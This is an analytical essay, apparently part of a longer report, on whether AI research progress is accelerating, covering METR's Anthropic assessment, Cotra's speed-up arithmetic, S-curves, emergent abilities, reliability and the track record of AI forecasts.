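A change in the mix of companies can also look like acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Throughout, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second, 6.4-fold in the third and 8-fold in the fourth,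 although neither company has sped up. METR avoided this problem by studying only Anthropic, but if Anthropic happened to grow slowly before late 2025, its later growth would look more exceptional than it was.

#### Causes and missing evidence

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and Brinsa mentions one researcher who thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

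Readers can't check the guess, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It also reports that one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Even the full evidence would not have settled the matter, since METR describes much of it as open to several plausible interpretations. The public figures reasonably support the claim that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but the claim that AI is the main cause depends much more on trust in METR.

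### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of progress at a company full of AI agents implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers themselves, perhaps tenfold. She derives this in three steps, each with its own assumption.

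She starts from effective compute, which is the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the improvements in algorithms and model design that get more out of the same hardware. Growth rates of factors in a product add up. If training compute keeps growing as before, the multipliers have to supply the whole acceleration. Let s be their share of the original growth and p the acceleration of progress as a whole. The growth rate of the multipliers must then rise by a factor of

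m = 1 + (p − 1)/s.

For p = 2, m is 3 if the multipliers supplied half of the original growth and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds. Cotra considers this range reasonable but widens it to between 2 and 3 because the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. Genewein and colleagues give a fourfold yearly increase in the compute for the largest training runs and a threefold to sixfold gain from algorithms. These trends imply that m is between 2.8 and 3.3.

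Next, Cotra considers what it takes to find these improvements. Researchers need to test their ideas, and the tests use computing power. She assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on two inputs:

R = L^a · K^(1−a).

R is the rate of discovery, L is research labour, K is compute for experiments, and a measures how much labour matters. Cotra treats the two inputs as about equally important, so a is one half. If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, multiplying R by m takes m² times the labour. Making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

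The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and each new one takes more work. Growth in headcount and computing power made up for this at the old pace but not at the new one, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress from slowing down again. After several months of faster progress, Cotra estimates that the necessary speed-up has reached perhaps tenfold. She means that it is as if ten working days passed inside Anthropic for every day outside. This is different from each researcher becoming a team of ten, since large teams lose much of their time to coordination.

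The result is very sensitive to its inputs. If discoveries must come three times as fast, labour has to rise by a factor of about 5 with a at 0.7 instead of 0.5, and by about 39 with a at 0.3. METR's own uncertainty widens the range further. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up in progress, and s and a are both one half, the first two steps imply a labour speed-up of only 2.2 when progress has sped up by a factor of 1.3, but almost 18 when it has sped up by a factor of 3. Even before any forecasting, a roughly twofold range in the original measurement has become an eightfold range in the implied labour speed-up.

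Cotra finds some support in Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but he objects that this feeling is weak evidence of how fast a company's models improve. METR also treated the polls as very loose evidence. On Cotra's assumptions, though, the two figures don't conflict. A 12-fold speed-up of labour multiplies discoveries by about 3.5, and if discoveries supplied half of the original growth, total progress rises by a factor of 2.2.

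Kwa (2026), also at METR, used the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate how much researchers' output had grown. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. If a line of code is worth as much as before, all the standard economic models Kwa tried imply that researchers more than doubled their output. This estimate is a lower bound and covers only coding agents, and other METR staff disagree with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier judged even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. It defined such a speed-up as one that would leave Anthropic as well off as if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work every hour. A tenfold speed-up is therefore far from settled, but it is harder to dismiss because METR found some acceleration.

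### If the acceleration compounds

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Cotra writes that if this loop keeps strengthening, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as AI more capable than large organisations of people.

A small change in how the loop behaves has an enormous effect on such an extrapolation. Suppose the first doubling of some capability takes 3.6 months and each later doubling takes a fixed factor q times as long as the one before. The first n doublings then take

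3.6 · (1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1)) = 3.6 · (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q) months.

If q is below 1, this sum never exceeds 3.6/(1 − q), however many doublings there are. With q at 0.8, infinitely many doublings fit into 18 months.

| Each doubling takes | Growth after 12 months | Growth after 24 months | Months to a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% longer than the last | 7-fold | 25-fold | 42 |
| 10% longer | 8-fold | 41-fold | 32 |
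| equally long | 10-fold | 102-fold | 24 |
| 10% shorter | 14-fold | about 1,400-fold | 18 |
| 20% shorter | 30-fold | no finite value | 14 |

Genewein and colleagues call this kind of growth hyperbolic. Nothing real grows to infinity, and they expect frictions to slow the growth long before the mathematical endpoint, but they say nobody knows when those frictions will set in. The time needed for a 100-fold gain again varies much less than the level does, but it still varies by a factor of three across assumptions that start from the same measured pace and differ by only 10 or 20% per doubling.

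The AI Futures Project encountered this problem in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Simple extensions of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched the speed-up of 1.7, gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because the speed-up grew less steeply between the two points in those runs than in most of the others.

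All of these forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Only some of their methods build on METR's estimate. One of the others extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated, and another extends workers' reports of how much AI speeds them up. Still, the forecasters name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their new dates. This fits premise 2 well, because one report did much to change the forecasts of people who had already built a detailed model of this process.

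### S-curves and bottlenecks

Exponential growth in the real world ends at some point. Many technologies follow an S-curve, and the early part of an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. A logistic curve, the standard example, has the formula

x(t) = M / (1 + 2^(−(t − t₀)/d)),

where M is the ceiling and t₀ the time of the bend. Long before the bend, the quantity doubles every d months. Three doubling times before the bend, it is just 11% below the exponential that it seems to follow. At the bend it is at half the exponential, and three doubling times later at one ninth.

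With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the curve's shortfall thus grows from invisible to obvious in less than two years. METR's interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so a single measurement that imprecise could miss even the factor-of-two gap at the bend. An analyst who sees a straight line on a logarithmic chart can rule out a bend far in the past, but the bend may still be close.

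Ge and colleagues argued in an early 2026 preprint that the bend had come in June 2025. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls this "exponential blindness" and replies that OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that stayed on the exponential trend the day the preprint came out. Two releases alone are weak evidence because the measurements are so noisy, but later results are stronger evidence. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the bend. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a logistic curve with a bend in June would have a ceiling below five hours. Even the lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview is well above that.

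The later data refute that bend, but not the broader suspicion of Ge and colleagues that the trend consists of successive technologies, each of which levels off in turn. Reinforcement learning may be the current one. While it uses a tiny share of a developer's computing budget, the developer can increase it tenfold without buying new chips. Once it uses half the budget, it can only double before it has to grow with the budget as a whole. This is why *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would fall back.

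#### What could slow the research loop

Limited computing power for experiments is the factor most likely to slow the loop in which AI improves AI. Even if AI cuts the time needed to set up an experiment from two days to an afternoon, the experiment may still have to wait for a training run. The Cobb-Douglas formula understates this problem because it allows enough extra labour to make up for any shortage of compute. If a is one half, 100 times the labour gives ten times the discoveries, and 10,000 times the labour gives 100 times. But if a fifth of the time needed to improve a model is spent waiting for computers, and AI can't shorten that wait, even infinitely fast researchers could speed up progress only fivefold.

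Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what METR's result implies for each stage of the loop. In the first stage, better models add research labour, and he thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to believe. In the second, extra labour becomes extra research effort, and here his view changes only slightly. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless on its own. But this doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, or show whether important algorithms can be discovered only at larger scales of training. In the final stage, research effort produces better models, and Davidson thinks this works a little better than he had assumed, since some of the recent gains seem to have come easily.

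He concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but "could still go either way". METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Good training data could also run short, though Genewein and colleagues think developers may get around this fairly smoothly by letting models learn from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. They also think progress under the current approach could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

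### Telling a plateau, steady growth and acceleration apart

The most direct test is to compare the intervals between doublings, which stay equal under steady growth, shrink under acceleration and lengthen on the way to a plateau. But the curves take time to separate. In the table of doublings above, growth after one year ranges from 7-fold to 30-fold, a smaller spread than METR's uncertainty interval for Mythos Preview alone. After two years it ranges from 25-fold to well over 1,000-fold, and even a poor measurement could tell the extremes apart. Combining measurements of many models gives an answer sooner, as long as the tests contain enough long tasks.

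AECI scores could show earlier whether Anthropic's models made a single jump or now follow a steeper slope. dprkay reads the recent trend off METR's graph as 29 points a year, which makes the earlier one about 15. Over the next six months, the old slope would add 7 to 8 points and the new one 14 to 15. The relevant release dates are the internal ones, because the company may use a model for months before releasing it to the public, if it ever does. A flattening of the scores would be harder to interpret, because ability could still be rising, and only new, harder tests could rule that out. According to Bot Mutiny, METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already solve most of the questions.

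Other observations would help identify the cause. If growth in computing power slows and progress doesn't, compute is a weaker bottleneck than many people think. If researchers get ever more help from AI while models improve at the same pace as before, either ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra assumes, or experiments are slowing the researchers down. If both the help and the pace increase, the loop is strengthening. Competitors provide another check, since AI that speeds up research at Anthropic should soon do the same at other companies with models of similar strength. The figure of 1.4 for all developers together leaves room for doubt about that. It is also the only public number from METR for any of these comparisons, because Anthropic redacted parts of the analysis, including the estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks.

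## Why a steady trend can hide changes in kind

Premise 3 is that changes in kind occur at points that the trend does not show. The idea is older than machine learning. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could work out from those laws how large systems behave.

The physicist Anderson began with small molecules. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits on top of three hydrogen atoms like the tip of a pyramid, and it slips through to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips a tenth as often. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, so the sugar that living things make keeps the same twist. The same laws apply to all three molecules, and only the size differs. Prediction can be hard even for someone who knows the laws.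 Physicists knew all the laws needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone explained it.

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied this idea to AI. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, and "phase transition" for the sharp cases. Uranium changes sharply, starting a chain reaction once enough of it is in one place, whereas people specialise gradually as a population grows. One of his AI examples was GPT-3, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions although nobody had trained it to do so. He concluded that researchers who extrapolate trends should expect behaviour absent from earlier trends, and increasingly often. He based the claim about frequency on only four cases, from about 1995 to 2021, and admitted that recent events were probably over-represented.

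Anderson's claim is about explanation. He gave no dates, and he wondered whether his physical examples had any useful parallel in biology or culture. Steinhardt did make a forecast, but neither argument shows that a particular AI trend hides a jump. Whether it does depends on how gradual progress could produce one.

### Reliability multiplies

Let p be the chance that a system gets one step of a task right. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to find the length H at which the success rate falls to s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives

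H = ln s / ln p.

When the error rate 1 − p is small, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length.

| Success per step | Success on a 100-step task | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a system's success rate on single steps from 99% to 99.9% makes the tasks it can feasibly complete ten times longer, though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. A steady trend can also hide an abrupt change. If a system has a 50% horizon of H, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks of length H, it completes a task of length L with probability 2^(−L/H). If H doubles every 3.6 months, success on any fixed task rises from 5% to 80% in about 13 months. The horizon grows at the same pace throughout, but for someone who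 needs that one task done, AI goes from useless to fairly dependable.

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which word to look up at each step, and asked for a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best model that answered without reasoning first, fell below 50% within 15 steps. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 steps. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, which the researchers confirmed by inserting wrong answers into the record. Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps, and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. By the formula, these lengths correspond to 99.97% and 99.84%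 accuracy per step, so a gap of about an eighth of a percentage point makes a fivefold difference in length.

The formula fits real tasks only roughly. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. An agent's 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

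According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show whether an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the long tasks that agents complete are mostly the easy ones, so the failure rate can seem to fall even if it is constant within every task. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao also found that models did worse on the same opening steps when the whole task was twice as long. A forecaster who measures single steps on short tasks may therefore overestimate how well models will do on long ones.

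### When people can stop checking

A tool whose work someone must check line by line differs in kind from one whose work they can use unchecked. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour. Checking the AI's version takes half an hour, and if it is wrong, she does the task herself. A mistake that nobody notices leads to ten hours of lost work. If the AI succeeds with probability p, she saves 60p − 30 minutes per task if she checks its work and 60 − 600(1 − p) minutes if she doesn't.

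| AI's success rate | Minutes saved with checking | Minutes saved without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18 | −60 |
| 90% | 24 | 0 |
| 95% | 27 | 30 |
| 99% | 29 | 54 |

Raising the AI's success rate from 90% to 99% saves her five more minutes if she keeps checking, but 30 if she stops once checking takes more time than it saves. The effect on the number of tasks matters even more. She can get through at most two tasks an hour while she checks everything, but once she stops, her own time no longer limits how much the AI does. You can't tell from the success rate alone when she will stop, because that also depends on how long checks take and how bad mistakes are.

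Epoch's staff have stopped checking AI's work on basic charts but not on research. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Even the more accurate models gave different results from one run to the next, did worse when someone rephrased the request, and often wrongly predicted whether they would succeed. The last weakness matters especially because if a model could flag the doubtful tenth of its answers, an employee would only have to check those. A rising average can also hide a lack of progress towards the point where people stop checking.

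In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking, so a system becomes useful at a far lower success rate. OpenAI's October release covered fewer than one in ten of the problems it had given its model. That rate would be unacceptable in accounting, but a mathematician can ignore the failures and keep the proofs that pass.

### Abilities that work only together

To repair a program, an agent has to find the fault, write a correction and notice if the correction fails. If it has an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each step, it completes the repair 12.5% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 73% of the time. Its chance of success at each step has less than doubled, but it repairs almost six times as many programs.

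This is the same multiplication as before, but it is harder to forecast because different abilities can improve at different speeds and different benchmarks measure them. If the agent finds faults and writes corrections 95% of the time but notices failures only 5% of the time, it completes fewer than one repair in twenty. When the agent becomes useful depends almost entirely on its weakest ability, and perhaps nobody is measuring that ability.

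Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a combination of this kind in small language models. They studied copies saved during the training of models in five sizes, with ten random starting points per size. One task, continuing a sequence that had already appeared once, takes at least two attention heads, the components that select which earlier words a model uses. One head keeps track of the previous word, and another copies what followed it the first time. The models gave the right answer a very low probability for most of training, and then the probability jumped between one saved copy and the next. Transplanting attention patterns from the copy just after the jump into the copy just before it gave the earlier copy most of the ability, and using patterns from more heads had a stronger effect.

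The timing of the jump varied with the random start, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All the models were tiny by current standards, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but doesn't measure how often it matters in the largest systems.

### Dividing long projects

The time-horizon trend could also become uninformative beyond some task length, because people rarely do very long tasks in one piece. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as finding out why a test fails, can hardly be divided, since each action depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work divides a little better, a month's work divides fairly well, and companies nearly always split up projects that would take one person years. She compares such projects to a school test with 100 questions, which is a set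 of 100 tasks that take 30 seconds each.

If every large project could be split into tasks of 80 hours or less, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, and others would do it. Going from 40 hours to 80 would be one more doubling on a chart of task length, but it would remove the limit on how long a project agents could take on.

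Cotra thinks dividing large projects into small tasks for AI agents "probably won't fully work". People on a large project benefit from a sense of the whole that written instructions don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this sense might take two months, or about 330 working hours. Even that would not delay things for long. Agents that can do 80-hour tasks would need about two more doublings to do a task of that length, which would take about seven months at the current pace. She also suspects that some work can't be divided at all, such as a mathematician's year of work on one conjecture. Still, she thinks the approach may work surprisingly well for many software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do.

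Dividing a long project into short pieces works only if the pieces are consistently done right. A person-year of 2,000 hours divides into 25 pieces of 80 hours. If agents complete each piece half the time and nobody notices the failures, the whole project succeeds about once in 33 million attempts. If a dependable check catches every failure and the agents try again, they need two attempts per piece on average, or 50 in all. Dividing a project therefore removes the limit on its length only where good checks exist, and checks on single pieces can miss mistakes in how the pieces fit together.

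### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued since 2022 about whether jumps in ability are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and they collected dozens of examples. In three-digit addition and subtraction, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, while versions above a certain size did far better. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times as much training computation, so even they had misjudged what more scale would do.

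Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many apparent jumps in model ability come from how the tests are scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The average number of wrong digits changes much more gently, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. Small test sets exaggerate the jump further, because a model that is right once in a thousand times will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

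"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that apparent jumps in ability can come from how a test is scored. When the researchers gave partial credit for the same GPT-3 arithmetic answers, the jump disappeared, and with more test questions even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image recognition by choosing a suitable score. They did not claim that real jumps never happen.

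Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six of their tasks, they found that a finer measure improved while the usual scores stayed near chance. They objected that this improvement didn't predict the model size at which the usual scores would start to rise.

Later studies found jumps that remained under better scoring methods. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the exam questions, the probability models gave the right answer also started to rise only at that point, even though this measure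 has no all-or-nothing threshold.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. They reset the last layers of a small language model to random values, retrained it, and repeated this 80 times. With a certain mix of training data, some of the models learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required form, and the rest scored close to zero. Slightly larger models all learned it. In related experiments, the chance of learning a skill rose gradually with size, although each model either had the skill or lacked it. A developer that can afford only one very large training run gets one draw from such a distribution, so even a perfect theory could give only the probability that the model will learn the skill.

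Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong one 5%. If a larger model gives them 20% and 25%, it gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer twice the probability. On one science test, the probability of the right answer rose closely in line with computing power for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers took the wrong options into account, the relationship was that close for only 40% of the questions.

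Irregular progress is also common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the rest, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from this literature that well-chosen scores remove some but not all of the irregularity.

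Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in 2023 that many reported jumps were not jumps in the underlying ability, but this is of limited help to a forecaster. The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, because someone who needs a sum needs every digit to be right. Predicting that score from a smooth measure takes great precision. If a forecaster puts success per step at 99%, give or take half a percentage point, success on a 100-step task could be anything from 22% to 61%. The forecaster also has to choose the right task to measure before AI can do it, whereas Schaeffer and his colleagues started from tasks on which others had already reported a jump.

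### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Many future abilities have no useful test yet. Erdil bases his case against extrapolation on these abilities and gives examples of what extrapolation has missed. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do best where a programmer could write down rules for every contingency. Within a decade, neural networks were doing tasks for which nobody could write the rules. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do. The table left out programming, mathematics, answering questions, understanding texts and generating images.

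These failures were selected, so events since Erdil's March 2025 article are a fairer test. He expected AI to score very badly at first once good tests of remote work existed, and thought a straight line through the early scores might put success decades or even centuries away. Scores on the Remote Labor Index began at 2.5%, and a single score can't show a trend. Less than eight months later the best score was 16.1%, and a straight line through the two scores would reach 100% in about another four years. As Erdil had argued, extrapolation gave a usable date only after AI had begun to do the work.

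He also predicted that scientific reasoning would be easier to automate than economists assumed, because humans are less efficient at it than at seeing and moving. Consistent with this prediction, AI has since settled open problems in mathematics, while METR finds time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by sight.

His own method of setting dates is much weaker. He asks how much computation it would take to find learning algorithms as good as the brain's. He estimates that evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ operations and that people have used at most about 10³⁰ so far. He then assumes that success is equally likely at each of the 15 tenfold steps in between. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of those steps, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, but then says the true figure should be well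 above that. With an upper limit of 10³⁵, the same calculation gives 60%, so the result depends mostly on a guess about a limit that nobody can measure.

Erdil may also have trusted extrapolation too much for tasks that AI already does. METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen from 7 months to 3.6 months, so a forecaster who extended the old trend would have underestimated progress even on software tasks, where AI was already competent.

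### From capability to the economy

A system can gain a new ability without changing much outside the laboratory, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*. According to a summary by the technology publisher O'Reilly, they think even AI with fully general abilities would take decades to spread through the economy, because companies have to fit it into complicated routines, train staff, satisfy regulators and deal with security risks. If they are right, even a sudden change in what AI can do would reach the economy gradually, and institutions would have time to adapt. O'Reilly sees some support for this in how slowly companies have moved from trying AI to relying on it.

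In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil examines the calculation, in which language models could affect tasks that make up about 20% of US work, measured by wages. Automation would be profitable for about 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of all work. AI would cut the cost of these tasks by 15%, which raises their productivity by about 18%. Multiplying 4.6% by 18% gives a gain of about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for slightly better versions of the language models of 2024, but he expects AI to take on tasks that those models could not do at all. If AI could do 60% of the work and automating all of it were profitable, the same formula would give a gain of almost 11%.

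The evidence on jobs so far fits slow adoption better. AI agents still fail five out of six freelance projects, and none of the models that Epoch tested on its own employees' work met the required standard. Most employers therefore have little reason yet to hand whole jobs over to AI. But adoption could still speed up. O'Reilly, which watched companies take up the internet and open-source software, describes the usual pattern as "gradually, then suddenly". AI adoption would probably follow this pattern if many employers stopped checking AI's work at about the same level of reliability.

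Some fields also have few of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Programmers can use a new model the day it comes out, and the amount of code merged per day at Anthropic has grown eightfold. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude needed no regulator's approval, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

Cyberattacks meet even less resistance, because criminals don't worry about liability or wait for a security review. They can also use very unreliable tools. A bank could not let an agent that succeeds 1% of the time handle its payments, but an attacker who sends the same agent against 300 independent targets has a 95% chance of breaking into at least one.

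## How forecasts of AI have fared

By late 2026 many AI forecasts with target dates had come due, so we can test the argument's premises against them. If small errors about the growth rate compound, forecasts should hold up for a few months and go wrong over two years. If trends hide changes in kind, forecasters should miss those changes by more than they miss scores on a familiar test. Both patterns appear in the record. Some confident forecasts also predicted much faster progress than occurred, and some unexciting ones were right.

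### The LEAP panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly collected numerical forecasts about AI from the same people. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute also puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and to 1,400 members of the public (*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's 2025 announcement).

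Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many of these forecasts with what had happened by October. He had joined the panel in August 2025. The table shows some of the panel's median forecasts and the outcomes.

| Asked in | Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | similar to experts | 27% | 40% |
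| Summer 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Summer 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Autumn 2025 | US work hours assisted by AI, 2025 | 4% | similar to experts | – | 5.7% |
| Late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | 14% | – | – | 33% soon afterwards |
| Spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

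The forecasts for the end of 2025 were a little low but reasonable. Panelists also give a 25th and a 75th percentile, and think the outcome is as likely to fall between them as outside. For FrontierMath at the end of 2025, the experts' typical range was 23% to 41%, and the outcome was 40%. Their typical 75th percentile was 70% for the end of 2027 and 93% for 2030. AI passed the first more than a year early and the second four years early. The same experts made all these forecasts on the same day, and only the ones for 2027 and 2030 went wrong.

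Todd gives his FrontierMath forecast as 32% for the end of 2026, which would be 62 points too low. But the panel asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030, not 2026. If his figure was for the end of 2025, it was only 8 points too low. That reading also fits his remark that he was more bullish than most, since 32% for 2026 would have been well below the path the experts expected.

Todd also writes that most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI got there in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's own figures, which are slightly more favorable to the forecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. This exceeded the public's median forecast but fell just short of the experts' and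 superforecasters' medians. Still, nearly eight months of the year remained, and at METR's latest doubling time, reaching 3.5 hours would take less than three more weeks.

In the same survey, the median expert predicted that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in 2030. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, which is five months at the latest pace and less than ten at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. The experts' date therefore makes sense only if growth slows a great deal, and METR's November figures show no such slowdown.

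The forecasters underestimated how much AI would be used at work but overestimated how fast that use would grow. The institute had told them that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in 2024, and they expected this share to double to about 4% by 2025. The actual 2025 share was 5.7%, but a later version of the study behind the 2% figure implies that the 2024 share was about 4.1%, so use grew only 1.4-fold.

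Todd reports that superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (the latest month's revenue times twelve) to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had reached $100 billion by July.

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did better, and company leaders came closest, though they expected slightly faster progress than occurred. The panel's data support only part of this ranking. The public did expect less than the experts on most questions, but experts and superforecasters gave almost the same numbers for FrontierMath and time horizons. An earlier contest had a similar result. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally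 accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### One year ahead

Forecasters did best in a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were junior people in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median answers with the outcomes.

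| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
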